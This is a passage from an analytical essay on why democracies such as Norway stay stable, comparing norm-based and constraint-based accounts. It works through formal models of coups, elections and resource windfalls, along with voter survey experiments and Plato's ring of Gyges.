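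In the logarithmic example, suppose a failed attempt leaves the faction with an income of 1, however rich the country is. In the country with an income of 10, failure lowers the faction's utility by 1.61 and success raises it by 0.69, so the faction needs a 70% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. In the country with an income of 100, failure lowers its utility by 3.91 while success still raises it by only 0.69, so it needs an 85% chance.

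Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, reaches the same conclusion using a model in which parties propose how to redistribute income and then decide whether to accept the election result. In the model, democracy prevails in rich countries because "too much is at stake in turning against it". Democratic culture is a feature of the equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course. If that is right, the commitment that Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán measured could be partly a result of how much is at stake.

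The argument now depends on the fear of losing everything and has little to do with satiation. That fear is *C* in the notation from the Norwegian case, and it stops mattering once success is certain. So if AI lowered the risk of a failed attempt, it would weaken this version of the argument.

The Norway commenter also predicted generous redistribution, and the models offer some support for this. In *The Political Economy of Redistribution under Democracy*, Przeworski and Benhabib (2004) ask how much a democracy can redistribute before the rich turn against it, and how little it can redistribute before the poor do. In their model, the median voter does best by redistributing as much as possible as soon as possible, short of provoking a rebellion. Governments keep to this plan only if voters punish those that depart from it. The poor's share therefore depends partly on two forms of leverage,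 their own ability to rebel and voters' ability to punish governments.

A 2006 version by Benhabib and Przeworski adds the assumption that people value the freedom that comes with democracy. As SSRC summarises it, the rich would rather pay some redistributive taxes than give up their freedom. The poor prefer the money they receive to a coup that might fail, and they would lose their freedom whether or not it succeeded.

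If a faction places a fixed value on freedom, wealth can make seizing power no longer worthwhile. Suppose the faction's utility is −1/*c* and freedom is worth 0.05 to it. Taking everything would gain it 0.10 in the poorer country, so it gives up freedom for the money. In the richer country it would gain only 0.01, so it keeps democracy even if nobody could stop it from taking over. This is the strongest form of the satiation argument because it doesn't depend on a risk of failure, but it still requires utility to flatten quickly. With logarithmic utility, the gain from taking everything is the same at every income, so wealth makes no difference. However rich the country was, the faction would seize power if freedom were worth 0.5 to it, but not if freedom were worth 1.

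A rich family that backs a coup will live under the dictator and may lose its freedom, but the dictator loses none. SSRC objects that such arguments treat "the rich" and "the poor" as if each could act as one, and ignore the gap between a group and the politicians who represent it. If a leader gives up power for the sake of other people's freedom, the explanation is the leader's scruples, as in the norm account.

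Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy*, also assume that people value political rights as well as goods. In their model, citizens divide their time between earning money and political activism, and higher wages reduce political liberties in poor countries. Valuing freedom therefore doesn't guarantee that every increase in income helps democracy. Citizens' activism protects freedom in the model, but it would be of little use if rulers could ignore it.

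### When the state holds all the money

In the examples so far, the faction keeps half of national income under democracy. SSRC suggests that the appeal of seizing power depends on how much office-holders lose when they leave. After Jimmy Carter lost the American presidency in 1980, he could join company boards, write books or set up foundations, and could have become richer than any president does in office. In a poor country, a defeated politician may have no comparable opportunities.

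SSRC extends this to economies that depend on exporting a single commodity, where elites often need access to political power to stay rich. A democracy with such an economy might be vulnerable even at an income that would normally make it safe. If so, the diversity of the economy matters more than its size.

Suppose the party in power in the country with an income of 100 controls nearly all the rents, and a faction out of office gets only a tenth of the income. With utility of −1/*c*, the faction would gain 0.09 by taking everything. That is more than the 0.05 that freedom is worth, and almost as much as the faction with half the income would gain in the country that is ten times poorer.

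If rents made up 95% of Norway's GDP, its economy would be about as undiversified as a country's can be. The Norway commenter would probably reply that a tenth of an enormous income is still enormous, and that Norwegian governments would share the money widely. The first point holds if incomes are large enough, because under the utility function −1/*c*, people who are already very rich gain very little from consuming more. The second assumes that winners would keep sharing when they no longer had to.

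### Status, policy and safety

People also want power for reasons other than money. Przeworski's lecture slides, *Studying Democracy*, list among the sources of political conflict scarce goods such as land and income, people's views about how others should behave, and "a sheer desire for power".

Status depends on rank, and a country has only one highest office however rich it becomes. SSRC remarks that a professor is bothered more by earning $5,000 less than the colleague in the next office than by earning $500,000 less than the lawyer next door. If being first is worth a fixed amount to a politician, national wealth doesn't change that part of *B*. Wealth could even make status more important relative to money, because the politician has less use for more money.

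People who want power to control policy are harder to buy off, because some disputes allow no compromise. SSRC predicts that democracies will cope better with conflicts over income, which can be divided, than with conflicts over religion, race or ethnicity. Personal wealth will not compensate a politician who believes that the other side permits murder or is about to lose a war. Such a politician can also achieve more by controlling a rich state, since a government with ten times the revenue can do more to reshape a country. For people who want power to carry out a project, *B* may grow with income without any obvious limit.

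People who have as much as they want also want to keep it, which gives them a reason to fear rivals. In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski asks why rival forces take turns in office when they could agree once and for all on a division that reflects their strength. He answers that no agreement can cover every situation. Somebody has to decide the rest, and a permanent dictator could use that power to weaken the others until the agreement no longer protected them. A dictator's promise to leave the rich alone is therefore not credible, even if it is sincere when made.

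This can make wealth a reason to strike first. The faction with logarithmic utility and freedom worth 1 would never seize power for the money alone. But suppose a rival might seize power and leave the faction with an income of 1 and no freedom, and the faction could prevent this by seizing power first, with certain success. In the country with an income of 10, the faction strikes first if it thinks the rival is more than about 12% likely to seize power. In the country with an income of 100, about 6% is enough, because the faction has more to lose by waiting.

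The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations give the other more reason to worry, even if neither is greedy. A faction could safely wait if it were confident that soldiers, officials and voters would stop its rival, but it would then be relying on a constraint on the rival.

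## The constraint account of democratic stability

On the constraint account, a party that loses an election leaves office because it expects to do worse by staying. A democracy is self-enforcing if obeying election results is in each powerful actor's interest, given what the others will do. Written rules depend on people to enforce them, so those people need their own reasons to punish a party that ignores the result.

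### Why losers wait

In the simplest version of Przeworski's argument, a coin toss decides after each term whether the incumbents stay in office. A government chosen this way has no electoral reason to behave well. Both sides may still accept the result, because a loser who might win the next toss can do better by waiting than by fighting.

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, works out when this holds for two parties. Let *e* be a party's chance of winning each election, *r* its chance of winning a fight for permanent power, and α the share of the value of office that a fight would destroy. Both parties prefer elections if

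(1 − α)*r* ≤ *e* ≤ (1 − α)*r* + α

The left-hand inequality holds when the party expects at least as much from elections as from fighting, and the right-hand one holds when its rival does. Suppose a fight would destroy 20% of the value of office. If the parties are equally strong, both will accept elections as long as each has between a 40% and a 60% chance of winning them. A party that would win a fight nine times out of ten needs at least a 72% chance of winning elections. A party that has just lost needs a slightly higher chance than it otherwise would, because it must wait a term before it can take office. If it values the next term at 90% of the present one, the minimum for equally strong parties rises from 40% to 44%.

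The value of office doesn't appear in the condition. If oil makes office ten times more valuable, fighting and waiting for the next election both become ten times more attractive. In the notation from the Norwegian case, *C* includes the loss of every later chance at office, so it grows along with *B*. A windfall can still do harm in this model by changing the odds. An incumbent who spends the money on a loyal army raises its own *r*, and one who spends it on winning votes lowers its rival's *e*. Fighting might also destroy less if income from a few offshore platforms survives a coup better than income from factories and offices.

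Przeworski thinks that votes, unlike a coin toss, show how many people are on each side and therefore roughly who would win a fight. But he adds that votes stop showing who would win once warfare becomes professional and technical. A party with few voters and a loyal modern army would have little to fear from being outvoted.

Some of Przeworski's evidence fits the idea that losers need hope of winning later. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. The causation in the first result could also run the other way, since a party that is already dismantling a democracy may win very large majorities.

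The political science website Good Authority points out that the same reasoning can undo a democracy. If one party calls a fair election a fraud and tries to overturn it by force, its rival may conclude that it will never win another election once that party is back in power. The rival then has less reason to obey the rules itself.

The model assumes that each party can fight. A party can fight only if enough people are willing to take risks for it, or at least to resist its opponent, and each person may prefer to leave that to others.

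### One ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which each person would act if enough others did but cannot be sure they will. His model is a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can abuse one group, both or neither, and each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler or acquiesce. A group loses something by challenging the ruler, and a challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

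The payoffs in this example are invented. If the ruler respects everyone's rights, the ruler gets 5 and each group gets 10. Abusing a group transfers 4 from that group to the ruler. Each group that joins a challenge loses 1. If both groups join, the ruler loses office and the victims get back what the ruler took. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, group A and group B, in that order.

| Who challenges | Ruler abuses only B | Ruler abuses both |
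|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9, 10, 6 | 13, 6, 6 |
| Only A | 9, 9, 6 | 13, 5, 6 |
| Only B | 9, 10, 5 | 13, 6, 5 |
| Both | 0, 9, 9 | 0, 9, 9 |

If the ruler abuses only B, A gets 10 by acquiescing and 9 by challenging, whatever B does. B can work this out and has no reason to mount a challenge that would fail and leave it worse off. The abuse therefore succeeds, and the ruler ends up with 9 instead of 5. A need not dislike B or approve of the abuse for this to happen.

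Abusing both groups is riskier, because both will challenge the ruler if each expects the other to, and the ruler will then lose office. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither will challenge. In both cases, neither group can gain by changing course alone, so the outcome depends on what the groups expect of each other.

A has a reason to help B if the game repeats. Suppose each group expects that if it ever fails to help, the other will never help again and the ruler will abuse them both from then on. If A stays at home while the ruler abuses B, A saves 1 now but loses 4 in every later period. Helping is worthwhile if A values the next period at least a fifth as much as the present one.

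As Fearon notes, even a group that profits from the abuse may have reason to resist it. If the ruler gives group A some of what group B lost, A can't be sure the payments will last once B no longer has a reason to defend A. Oil weakens this argument, because a ruler with a large oil income can afford to keep paying A and gains less by turning on it later.

The two groups also have to agree on what counts as abuse. The ruler might close a newspaper that is popular with B but that A sincerely believes was inciting violence. A sees no abuse to resist, and B concludes that A can't be relied on. The ruler has then broken up the alliance, though neither group meant to abandon it. The groups can disagree about taxes, religion and who should govern, as long as they agree on which acts both will resist.

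A constitution can provide such a list of acts, but Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 fail within sixteen years. They argue that a constitution survives if each side can punish the other for breaking it and both are better off keeping it. Many successful new democracies gave the old elite some protection against the majority, such as extra seats in the legislature or an upper chamber with a veto. Voters in such a country get less of what they want from elections, but the people most able to overthrow the system have less reason to do so.

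### What an election tells everyone

In Weingast's model, the two groups can see everything the ruler does. Fearon's model starts from the fact that each citizen in a country of millions sees only a small part of what the ruler does.

A ruler receives some income each period and decides how much to give each citizen. Citizens can protest at a cost, and the ruler loses office if enough of them do. Suppose first that everyone can see what everyone else gets. The ruler can take the whole income once and then lose office, or keep a smaller amount every period. If the income is 100 and the ruler values each period at 90% of the one before, the two options are equally good when the ruler keeps 10 and gives away 90. The threat of protest can therefore get the citizens up to 90, even without elections.

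Now suppose citizens see only their own share, and nobody notices a protest by a single person. The ruler can stop paying any one citizen without consequences, since the victim can neither remove the ruler alone nor alert anyone else. Fearon proves that the only peaceful outcome is then for the ruler to keep everything.

Elections give the citizens something they can all see:

1. Everyone knows when the next election is due, so everyone notices if the ruler cancels it.
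2. Citizens whom the ruler has cheated vote against the ruler, and the count shows everybody how many of them there are.
3. If the ruler loses and stays in office, everyone notices that too.
4. Citizens protest against a cancelled election or an ignored result because each expects the others to, and expects that nobody will protest in future if they fail to do so now.

Elections also save citizens from unnecessary revolts. Times are sometimes bad under an honest ruler, and citizens often can't tell bad luck from theft. Without elections, citizens can keep the ruler honest only by rebelling whenever times are bad. Elections let them vote the ruler out instead, and the ruler leaves because staying would bring on a rebellion.

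A larger national income makes this arrangement easier to sustain, because citizens have more to lose while protesting is no harder or riskier than before. In Fearon's model, then, a windfall is dangerous only if the ruler spends it on making protest harder or riskier, or on enough force to defeat any number of protesters.

Fearon acknowledges that subtle fraud is the weak point. Everyone notices a cancelled election, but people get different impressions when a ruler bans one candidate, buys a television station, fills the electoral commission with supporters and adds some votes in a few districts. Each step is too small to serve as a signal to act. Fearon cites Putin's gradual undermining of Russian democracy as an example.

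Election monitors can help by announcing a verdict that everybody hears. Their reports prompted the mass protests in Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05, which brought down a government that had tried to win by fraud. Monitors may also reduce fraud. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random, Hyde found that the incumbent did almost 6% worse in the first round at the stations they visited.

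Fearon's broader evidence for coordination is that many countries became democracies at about the same time. Between 1989 and 1992, the democratic share of the world's countries rose from about a third to almost half, with 31 transitions, 18 of them outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It is unlikely that so many countries reached the right level of income or equality in the same four years. It is much more plausible that people who watched one crowd succeed expected their own neighbours to protest too. But this evidence is about how democracies emerge, and it supports the constraint account of persistence only if citizens remain as ready to act once they have elections.

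The published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), adds a faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. The winners could promise to compensate it for leaving office, but it has no reason to believe they will pay once it has left. A party system in which today's losers may win later can solve this problem by giving the faction Przeworski's reason to wait, but voters then have less control over what governments do.

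### When only elites can punish

Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, ask whether elections could survive if citizens could vote but never rebel. They point out that dictators have more to fear from coups by insiders than from popular revolts. In their model, a leader can give away the patronage that comes with office, but not the prestige and command. Insiders have less reason to attempt a coup if they might win an election later.

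In this model, a leader who loses an election and stays in office faces no protest, but voters conclude that the leader is a tyrant and never vote for that leader again. The leader can then no longer use elections to offer insiders a fair chance of office, and must either buy them off with patronage or face repeated coup attempts. If there is enough patronage to buy them off, a losing leader does better by staying, so democracy can survive only where patronage is scarce.

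The limit can be low. Suppose half of all coups succeed and each member of the elite has a one in ten chance of dying from other causes in any period. By the model's formulas, democracy is then impossible once patronage makes up more than about 31% of the value of office. If incumbents win only half of their elections, the limit is below 7%. It is higher where incumbents usually win, because whoever overthrows a tyrant can expect the same advantage, which makes insiders more eager to try. Bidner and colleagues point out that this reverses the result in Przeworski's and Fearon's models, where a strong incumbent advantage endangers democracy because a loser has little hope of returning to office.

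Elections constrain leaders in a way that coin tosses could not, because a leader who refuses to leave office can't make a deal with millions of voters to forget the matter. If the elite shared power by tossing coins, a leader who lost a toss and stayed could make such a deal with the other insiders. They are supposed to punish the leader with coups, but a coup may kill them, so they and the leader would both be better off agreeing to start again. Insiders who expect this have little reason to fear the consequences of refusing to leave when their own turn comes.

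Bidner and colleagues predict that a large enough permanent rise in patronage always ends democracy, whereas Fearon's model implies that a larger income makes democracy easier to keep. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about who can punish a ruler. Protesters who can remove a ruler have more to protect in a richer country, but if only insiders can do so, the ruler uses the extra money to pay them to stay quiet. If rents made up 95% of Norway's GDP, the effect of the money would depend on which assumption was closer to the truth. It would also depend on how much of the rent a prime minister could personally hand out, because oil revenue becomes patronage only if officials, auditors and courts let the leader spend it that way.

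Bidner and colleagues' evidence is about autocracies opening up. In sub-Saharan Africa, elections became more competitive after the price of a country's main export fell, while the inclusion of ordinary people in politics did not clearly change. The researchers don't regard this as a formal test, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a rich democracy receives a windfall.

### Constraints that come before the money

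Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses a bargaining model to explain why a windfall might leave one country's constraints intact and prevent another country from ever building any. A group can make a ruler serve its interests if its loyalty is valuable and its threat to withdraw that loyalty is credible. Loyalty is valuable when the ruler's survival depends on it, and the threat is credible when the group would be better off withdrawing than supporting a ruler who ignores it. A general may be indispensable to a ruler but have no credible threat, because any successor would dismiss or kill the general. A voter may be willing to back a challenger, but a very popular incumbent does not need that vote.

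In the model, the ruler can keep a benefit, give it to elites or spend it on public goods for citizens. Each group can then comply, lobby for a change or withdraw its support. The ruler serves the citizens only if their support is valuable and they can credibly threaten to withdraw it, and if the elites either can't make a credible threat or matter less to the ruler's survival.

Oil revenue makes citizens' loyalty less valuable because the ruler no longer needs their taxes. According to Wiens, the effect depends on the constraints already in place. If citizens choose the government in competitive elections and can oversee its budget, the ruler still needs their votes and will spend the oil money in ways they like. A ruler who doesn't already face such constraints has no reason to create them. Rulers accept limits on their power in order to get cooperation they can't get otherwise, and a ruler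 with oil can pay for soldiers and officials without taxpayers' help.

It is easy to see why a ruler who needs nothing from citizens would offer them nothing, but harder to see why existing constraints would survive a windfall. Wiens says that such institutions generally make citizens' loyalty valuable and give them a credible threat, but citizens' votes are valuable to a ruler only if the ruler would have to leave after losing. The model assumes this without explaining who would enforce it. Ross's examples of politicians who dismantled good resource institutions to get at the rents suggest that somebody has to. Fearon's citizens or Bidner's insiders could enforce it, but then the constraints would survive only if the windfall left those people able and willing to act. If a ruler also stopped needing citizens' work and military service, only their votes would make their loyalty valuable.

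The argument is also hard to test, because it is about limits on the ruler's discretion, and a country can be a democracy without them. Wiens doesn't count Venezuela as a democracy that built constraints after becoming dependent on oil, because its presidents between 1958 and 1999 were elected but spent the oil money largely without oversight by Congress. This seems a reasonable reading of Venezuela, but the same reasoning could be used to explain away a failure by deciding afterwards that the constraints had never been firm. A fair test would have to classify countries by the institutions they had before the money arrived.

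### How much voters punish

In most of these models, somebody punishes a ruler for attacking democracy. In an established democracy, the easiest way to do that is to vote for the other candidate. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) used a survey experiment in August and September 2018 to test how many Americans would do so.

The 1,691 respondents made 21,604 choices, each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied at random in age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and policies. In some choices, one candidate held a position that violated a democratic principle, for example that a governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The rival's profile had a harmless item in its place, such as having served on a committee that set the legislature's schedule. Because the positions were assigned at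 random, their effect on a candidate's support measures what respondents would give up for democracy.

An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. In pairings that resembled real elections, where party and policy usually go together, the loss was only 3.5 points. A candidate who would otherwise get 55% of the vote would still win despite that loss.

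Party loyalty explains much of the weakness. When the candidates came from different parties and neither held an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate held one, the share fell to 54.8%, so only about 13% of the candidate's supporters defected. Republicans and Democrats punished the other party's candidates more severely than their own. Respondents seem to have known the practices were undemocratic, since the vast majority had correctly rated them that way one to three weeks earlier. They also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

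Voters may react differently to real candidates than to imaginary ones, so Graham and Svolik also studied Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives. One candidate assaulted a journalist on the eve of the vote, after many people had voted by post. Graham and Svolik estimated the assault's effect on his vote by comparing how postal and election-day votes shifted in each precinct. Voters punished the assault by crossing party lines only in moderate precincts, while those in heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal to their party.

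Newer research suggests that voters' beliefs about each other, and about democracy itself, affect how far they will tolerate violations of democratic norms. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated in Germany a 2023 experiment by Braley and colleagues that showed people their political opponents were more committed to democracy than they had thought. According to the entry *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* in FORRT's atlas of replications, this reduced the German participants' willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this result if people break the rules partly because they think the other side is about to.

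An experiment in Poland provides evidence on whether citizens agree on what counts as a violation. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes the experiment, which had nearly 2,000 participants and again used imaginary candidates. PoliSciData reports that respondents who gave less weight to liberal democratic norms were less likely to punish candidates who broke them. Like group A in the example of the closed newspaper, these voters may support democracy but don't see the act as an attack on it.

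These results considerably weaken the idea that ordinary voters reliably protect democracy, but they count less against Fearon's model. Graham and Svolik chose small violations, many of them legal, because real politicians use such methods, and Fearon expects citizens to have trouble acting together against violations of this kind. A cancelled election is a much clearer signal, and it might bring people into the streets who wouldn't change their vote over a gerrymander. The experiment can't show whether it would. The evidence suggests that the constraint is strongest against an open seizure of power and weakest against a gradual one, which rich democracies have more reason to fear.

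### Enough people in the right places

A defender of the constraint account can also reply that most citizens don't have to act. A loss of 3.5 points can decide a close election, and Graham and Svolik found that independents and people who only lean towards a party defect in large enough numbers to defeat an undemocratic candidate. These defections matter little in districts where one party is sure to win, so Graham and Svolik think officials there may have nothing to fear from voters.

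Outside elections, the necessary number may be smaller still. Fearon's equilibrium doesn't require everybody to protest. It requires only a group just large enough to remove the ruler, whose members know they are expected to act and each believe the arrangement will collapse if they personally fail to do so. Fearon admits that in a large population nobody would notice one person staying at home, and suggests treating the players as organised groups, such as associations or branches of government, that have already solved this problem internally. Soldiers and officials are obvious candidates, since a ruler who wants to ignore an election needs many of them to cooperate.

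But people strong enough to protect everyone can also sell that protection to the ruler. Fearon shows that the same model has equilibria in which the ruler pays only the people who could remove the ruler. The fewer of them there are, the more each can get. Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens, any ten of them could bring down the government, and the ruler can keep office by giving away 90 each period. If all citizens share this equally, each gets 0.09. If the ruler pays only the ten on call, each gets 9, a hundred times as much. The ten would refuse only if they feared what the other 990 could do to them or thought it wrong to abandon the others.

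## How to tell a norm from a constraint

Suppose the ruler in this example never offers the ten anything, because the ruler expects them to refuse. An outsider sees no bribe, no refusal and no protest, and would see the same if the ruler thought bribery was wrong or had nothing to gain from more power. A century without an attempt suggests that something kept every leader in that period from trying, but it doesn't show whether that was poor odds, a heavy penalty, a small gain or scruples.

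The norm and constraint accounts predict the same behavior in a democracy that nobody has attacked. Their predictions differ if circumstances change, for instance if the army becomes loyal to one party. Leaders may not know which account is true of themselves. Good Authority's *why do election losers accept their losses* quotes Przeworski's view that democracy is consolidated when nobody can imagine acting outside it. A politician may be unable to imagine a coup because it would be monstrous or because it would obviously fail, and someone who has never considered one has had no occasion to find out which reason applies.

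### When a norm is an expectation about other people

Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, describes institutions, roughly, as rules that people follow because they expect one another to follow them. A defeated minister leaves because officials will stop taking the minister's instructions, and each official stops because they expect the others to. This is both a norm, since everyone does what people in their position do in that country, and a constraint, since the minister can't stay in office without the officials' obedience. The norm and constraint accounts disagree only if some people would follow the rule without expecting others to, like the president who wanted a third term but thought it wrong to take one.

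Przeworski writes that "a democratic culture characterizes the equilibrium." People who all do best by obeying election results will probably share habits and beliefs that could be called a democratic culture, but this doesn't make the culture a separate cause of their obedience. *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* (Przeworski 2024) argues that self-interest is enough to explain why parties obey and that cultural explanations are highly unlikely.

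Some game theorists reserve the word "culture" for beliefs about events that never happen. *Democracia e cultura* (Przeworski, Cheibub and Limongi 2003) gives an example in which factory owners must either meet their workers' demands or ask the army to suppress the workers. If the owners believe the army would refuse, they meet the demands. If the workers believe the army would obey, they keep their demands modest and the owners have no reason to call on the army. Either way the soldiers stay in their barracks and democracy survives, even though the two beliefs are opposites.

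Przeworski and colleagues think this explains very little, because nobody can check such beliefs against experience, so people could believe anything. But the objection applies to the constraint account too. A leader who obeys the rules because a coup would fail also relies on a belief about something that never happens. The constraint could be much weaker than everyone thinks, and nobody would find out until somebody attempted a coup.

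Przeworski and colleagues also present evidence that culture isn't needed to explain which democracies survive. Older democracies break down less often, as we would expect if practising democracy taught people to value it. But they also tend to be richer, and once the researchers took income into account, a democracy's age made no difference to its chance of breaking down. They then simulated 1,000 histories for each of 135 countries, in which the chance of a regime change depended only on income and growth. The share of time countries spent under each kind of regime in the simulations correlated at 0.91 with the real share.

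This evidence is less decisive than it sounds. Each simulation began with the country's real regime, and regimes change rarely, so the simulations would have got many countries roughly right whatever caused the changes. The result about age counts only against norms that grow with practice, and norms may also change without it, since Argentina's elites seem to have changed their minds under a dictatorship.

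A norm explanation can also be empty. In Britain, an unwritten rule requires the monarch to appoint a prime minister who can command a majority in the House of Commons. Ingham points out that following this rule is part of what makes Britain a democracy. Saying that democracy would suffer if the monarch broke the rule is therefore like saying that a divorce would cause a marriage to collapse. For the same reason, "Norway's leaders follow a norm against seizing power" explains nothing if it means only that they don't seize power. A norm explanation has to include a motive that the leaders could have lacked.

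### Whose norm it is

A norm among citizens can be a constraint on their government. In *Democratic Values and Institutions*, Besley and Persson (2018) model an incumbent group that puts no value on democracy and chooses in each period between democracy and autocracy. Some citizens, whom they call "concerned", feel the loss of democracy as an injustice as well as a material loss, and they protest when the burden of protesting is low enough. The other citizens never find protesting worthwhile.

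If few citizens are concerned, the incumbent chooses autocracy. If many are, a protest would probably succeed, so the incumbent chooses democracy. In between, the incumbent chooses autocracy only when the rents are high. Democracy in this model survives because of what citizens value, but the incumbent keeps to it only because of the threat of protest.

The share of concerned citizens grows under democracy, where they are glad to live as they think people should, and shrinks under autocracy, where they are frustrated and fewer of the next generation adopt their values. Besley and Persson find in survey data that support for democracy is about 25% higher in countries that became democratic and stayed so than in countries with other histories. We would expect this pattern whether values protect democracy or democracy produces the values, so it doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

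The Norway argument therefore depends on who holds the norm. A norm held by Norwegian officers, officials and voters protects democracy only while a prime minister needs them, but one held by prime ministers themselves could still work when they need nobody.

### A model with room for both accounts

In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) model a leader's wish for office and the obstacles to keeping it as separate quantities. In each period the government receives income from natural resources. The incumbent spends some of it on things they value and can spend the rest on staying in power, by anything from buying votes to violent repression. A challenger then tries to take over. Caselli and Tesei count the country as a democracy if the incumbent spends nothing on staying in power and so competes fairly.

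The symbols are:

- *A*, the resource income in each period;
- Θ (theta), what holding office is worth to the incumbent in each period apart from the money;
- β (beta), how much the incumbent values the next period compared with the present one;
- Ω (omega), the challenger's chance of winning a fair contest; and
- δ (delta), how effective spending on staying in power is. If δ is 0.2, each unit of spending cuts the challenger's chance by about 18%.

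The incumbent's reasoning goes as follows:

1. An incumbent who always competes fairly gets *A* + Θ in each period until a challenger wins, and nothing after that. Allowing for the risk of losing and the lower value of later periods, office is worth *V* = (*A* + Θ)/(1 − β(1 − Ω)).
2. The first unit spent on staying in power costs one unit now. It lowers the challenger's chance by roughly δΩ, which is worth βδΩ*V* to the incumbent.
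3. The incumbent competes fairly as long as βδΩ*V* is no more than 1.

Solving for *A* gives the largest resource income at which the incumbent still competes fairly:

*A*₀ = (1 − β(1 − Ω))/(βΩδ) − Θ

Suppose β is 0.9 and Ω is 0.5, which makes a fair contest even. The threshold then depends on the other two quantities.

| Appeal of office, Θ | Effectiveness of spending, δ | Threshold, *A*₀ |
|---|---|---|
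| 1 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 11.2 |

Θ is close to the norm account, because a leader with a low Θ doesn't much want to be in office. δ is close to the constraint account, because it is low where money can't buy an election or an army. Being completely indifferent to office raises the income a leader can resist from 5.1 to 6.1. A leader who dislikes office as much as other people like five units of money can resist only 11.1. Each unit of distaste for office offsets one unit of income, so a large enough windfall outweighs any fixed amount of distaste.

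Once income is well above the threshold, indifference hardly matters. If *A* rises to 20 and δ is 0.2, a leader with a Θ of 1 spends about 9.1 on staying in power, which cuts the challenger's chance from 50% to about 8%. An indifferent leader spends about 8.7 and leaves the challenger about 9%. (Caselli and Tesei assume that Θ is above zero, so that somebody wants office even in a country without resources. The formula still works at zero once there is enough money to attract a challenger.)

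This result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the incumbent values the twentieth unit of money as much as the first, and loses everything on leaving office. It also assumes that subverting elections costs the incumbent only money, because the model has no term like *m*, the aversion to doing it. Adding a fixed amount of aversion would raise the threshold but not remove it.

Caselli and Tesei point out that the money could go to schools or hospitals, if the leader gets satisfaction from doing the job well. A modest prime minister who is convinced that the opposition would waste the oil money has the same reason to cling to office as one who would steal it.

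Satiation alone does not solve the problem, because a leader with more money than they can use also parts with it more easily. Suppose the incumbent is indifferent to office and gets a utility of log(1 + *c*) from spending *c*. The threshold then falls from 6.1 to about 3.2. Additional money is worth less to the incumbent, so they give up less by spending it on vote-buying or police, while losing office still means losing everything. Satiation helps if defeated leaders also live well. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, an earlier version of the paper, Caselli and Tesei (2011) suggest that the threshold is higher where former politicians can earn a good living, and that this could explain Norway.

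Constraints do better in the model. As δ approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, so a country where money can't buy power is safe at any income. Caselli and Tesei also note in a footnote that if a unit spent on public services does more to keep the incumbent in office than a unit spent on subversion, the incumbent spends only on public services. The country then stays democratic however large the windfall.

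This doesn't establish the constraint account over the norm account, because δ depends partly on norms. Caselli and Tesei expect δ to be lower where people defer less to those in power and will sacrifice more to challenge abuses, and these are the people Besley and Persson call concerned citizens. Θ measures how much a leader likes office, which is only one of the motives the norm account could rely on.

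In the model, too, a norm can be hard to tell from a constraint. A country where Θ is 1 and δ is 0.2 has the same threshold, 5.1, as one where Θ is 0 and δ is 0.24. Caselli and Tesei offer both a low Θ and a low δ as possible explanations for Norway, and we can't tell from its record which is right. But if enforcement weakened and δ doubled in the two hypothetical countries, their thresholds would fall to 2.1 and about 2.5. At an income of 2.3, the leader who enjoyed office (Θ = 1) would start to subvert elections and the indifferent one (Θ = 0) would not. An observer could therefore tell the countries apart only after enforcement had weakened.

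### The ring of Gyges

Plato imagined the extreme version of this test in the *Republic*. Glaucon, who is arguing with Socrates about why people behave justly, tells the story of a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia and finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. He then seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon predicts that if a just person and an unjust person each had such a ring, they would soon behave the same way.

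Glaucon defends an early constraint account. On this view, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and would least like to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Those who can't count on getting away with wrongdoing therefore agree to laws that protect them from being wronged. Someone strong enough to do wrong with impunity would be mad to agree.

In the notation from the Norwegian case, the ring sets *p* to 1, so only *B* and *m* still matter. A leader who would still refuse cannot have been acting out of fear. But we couldn't tell from the refusal whether the leader had scruples or merely had no use for more power, and we would need to know which to predict what the leader would do when the prize grew. To find out, we would have to offer the ring again with much bigger prizes, including one the leader wanted for other people's sake.

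A leader who follows a conditional norm might refuse the ring at first, then use it after learning that a rival has one. A test with only one ring would miss this.

No politician has had a ring of invisibility like the shepherd's in Plato's Republic. Even the shepherd needed more than invisibility once he was king, because he had to give orders to people who could see him. A leader who wants to stay in power must be sure of obedience as well as safe from punishment.

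### Evidence that could separate the accounts

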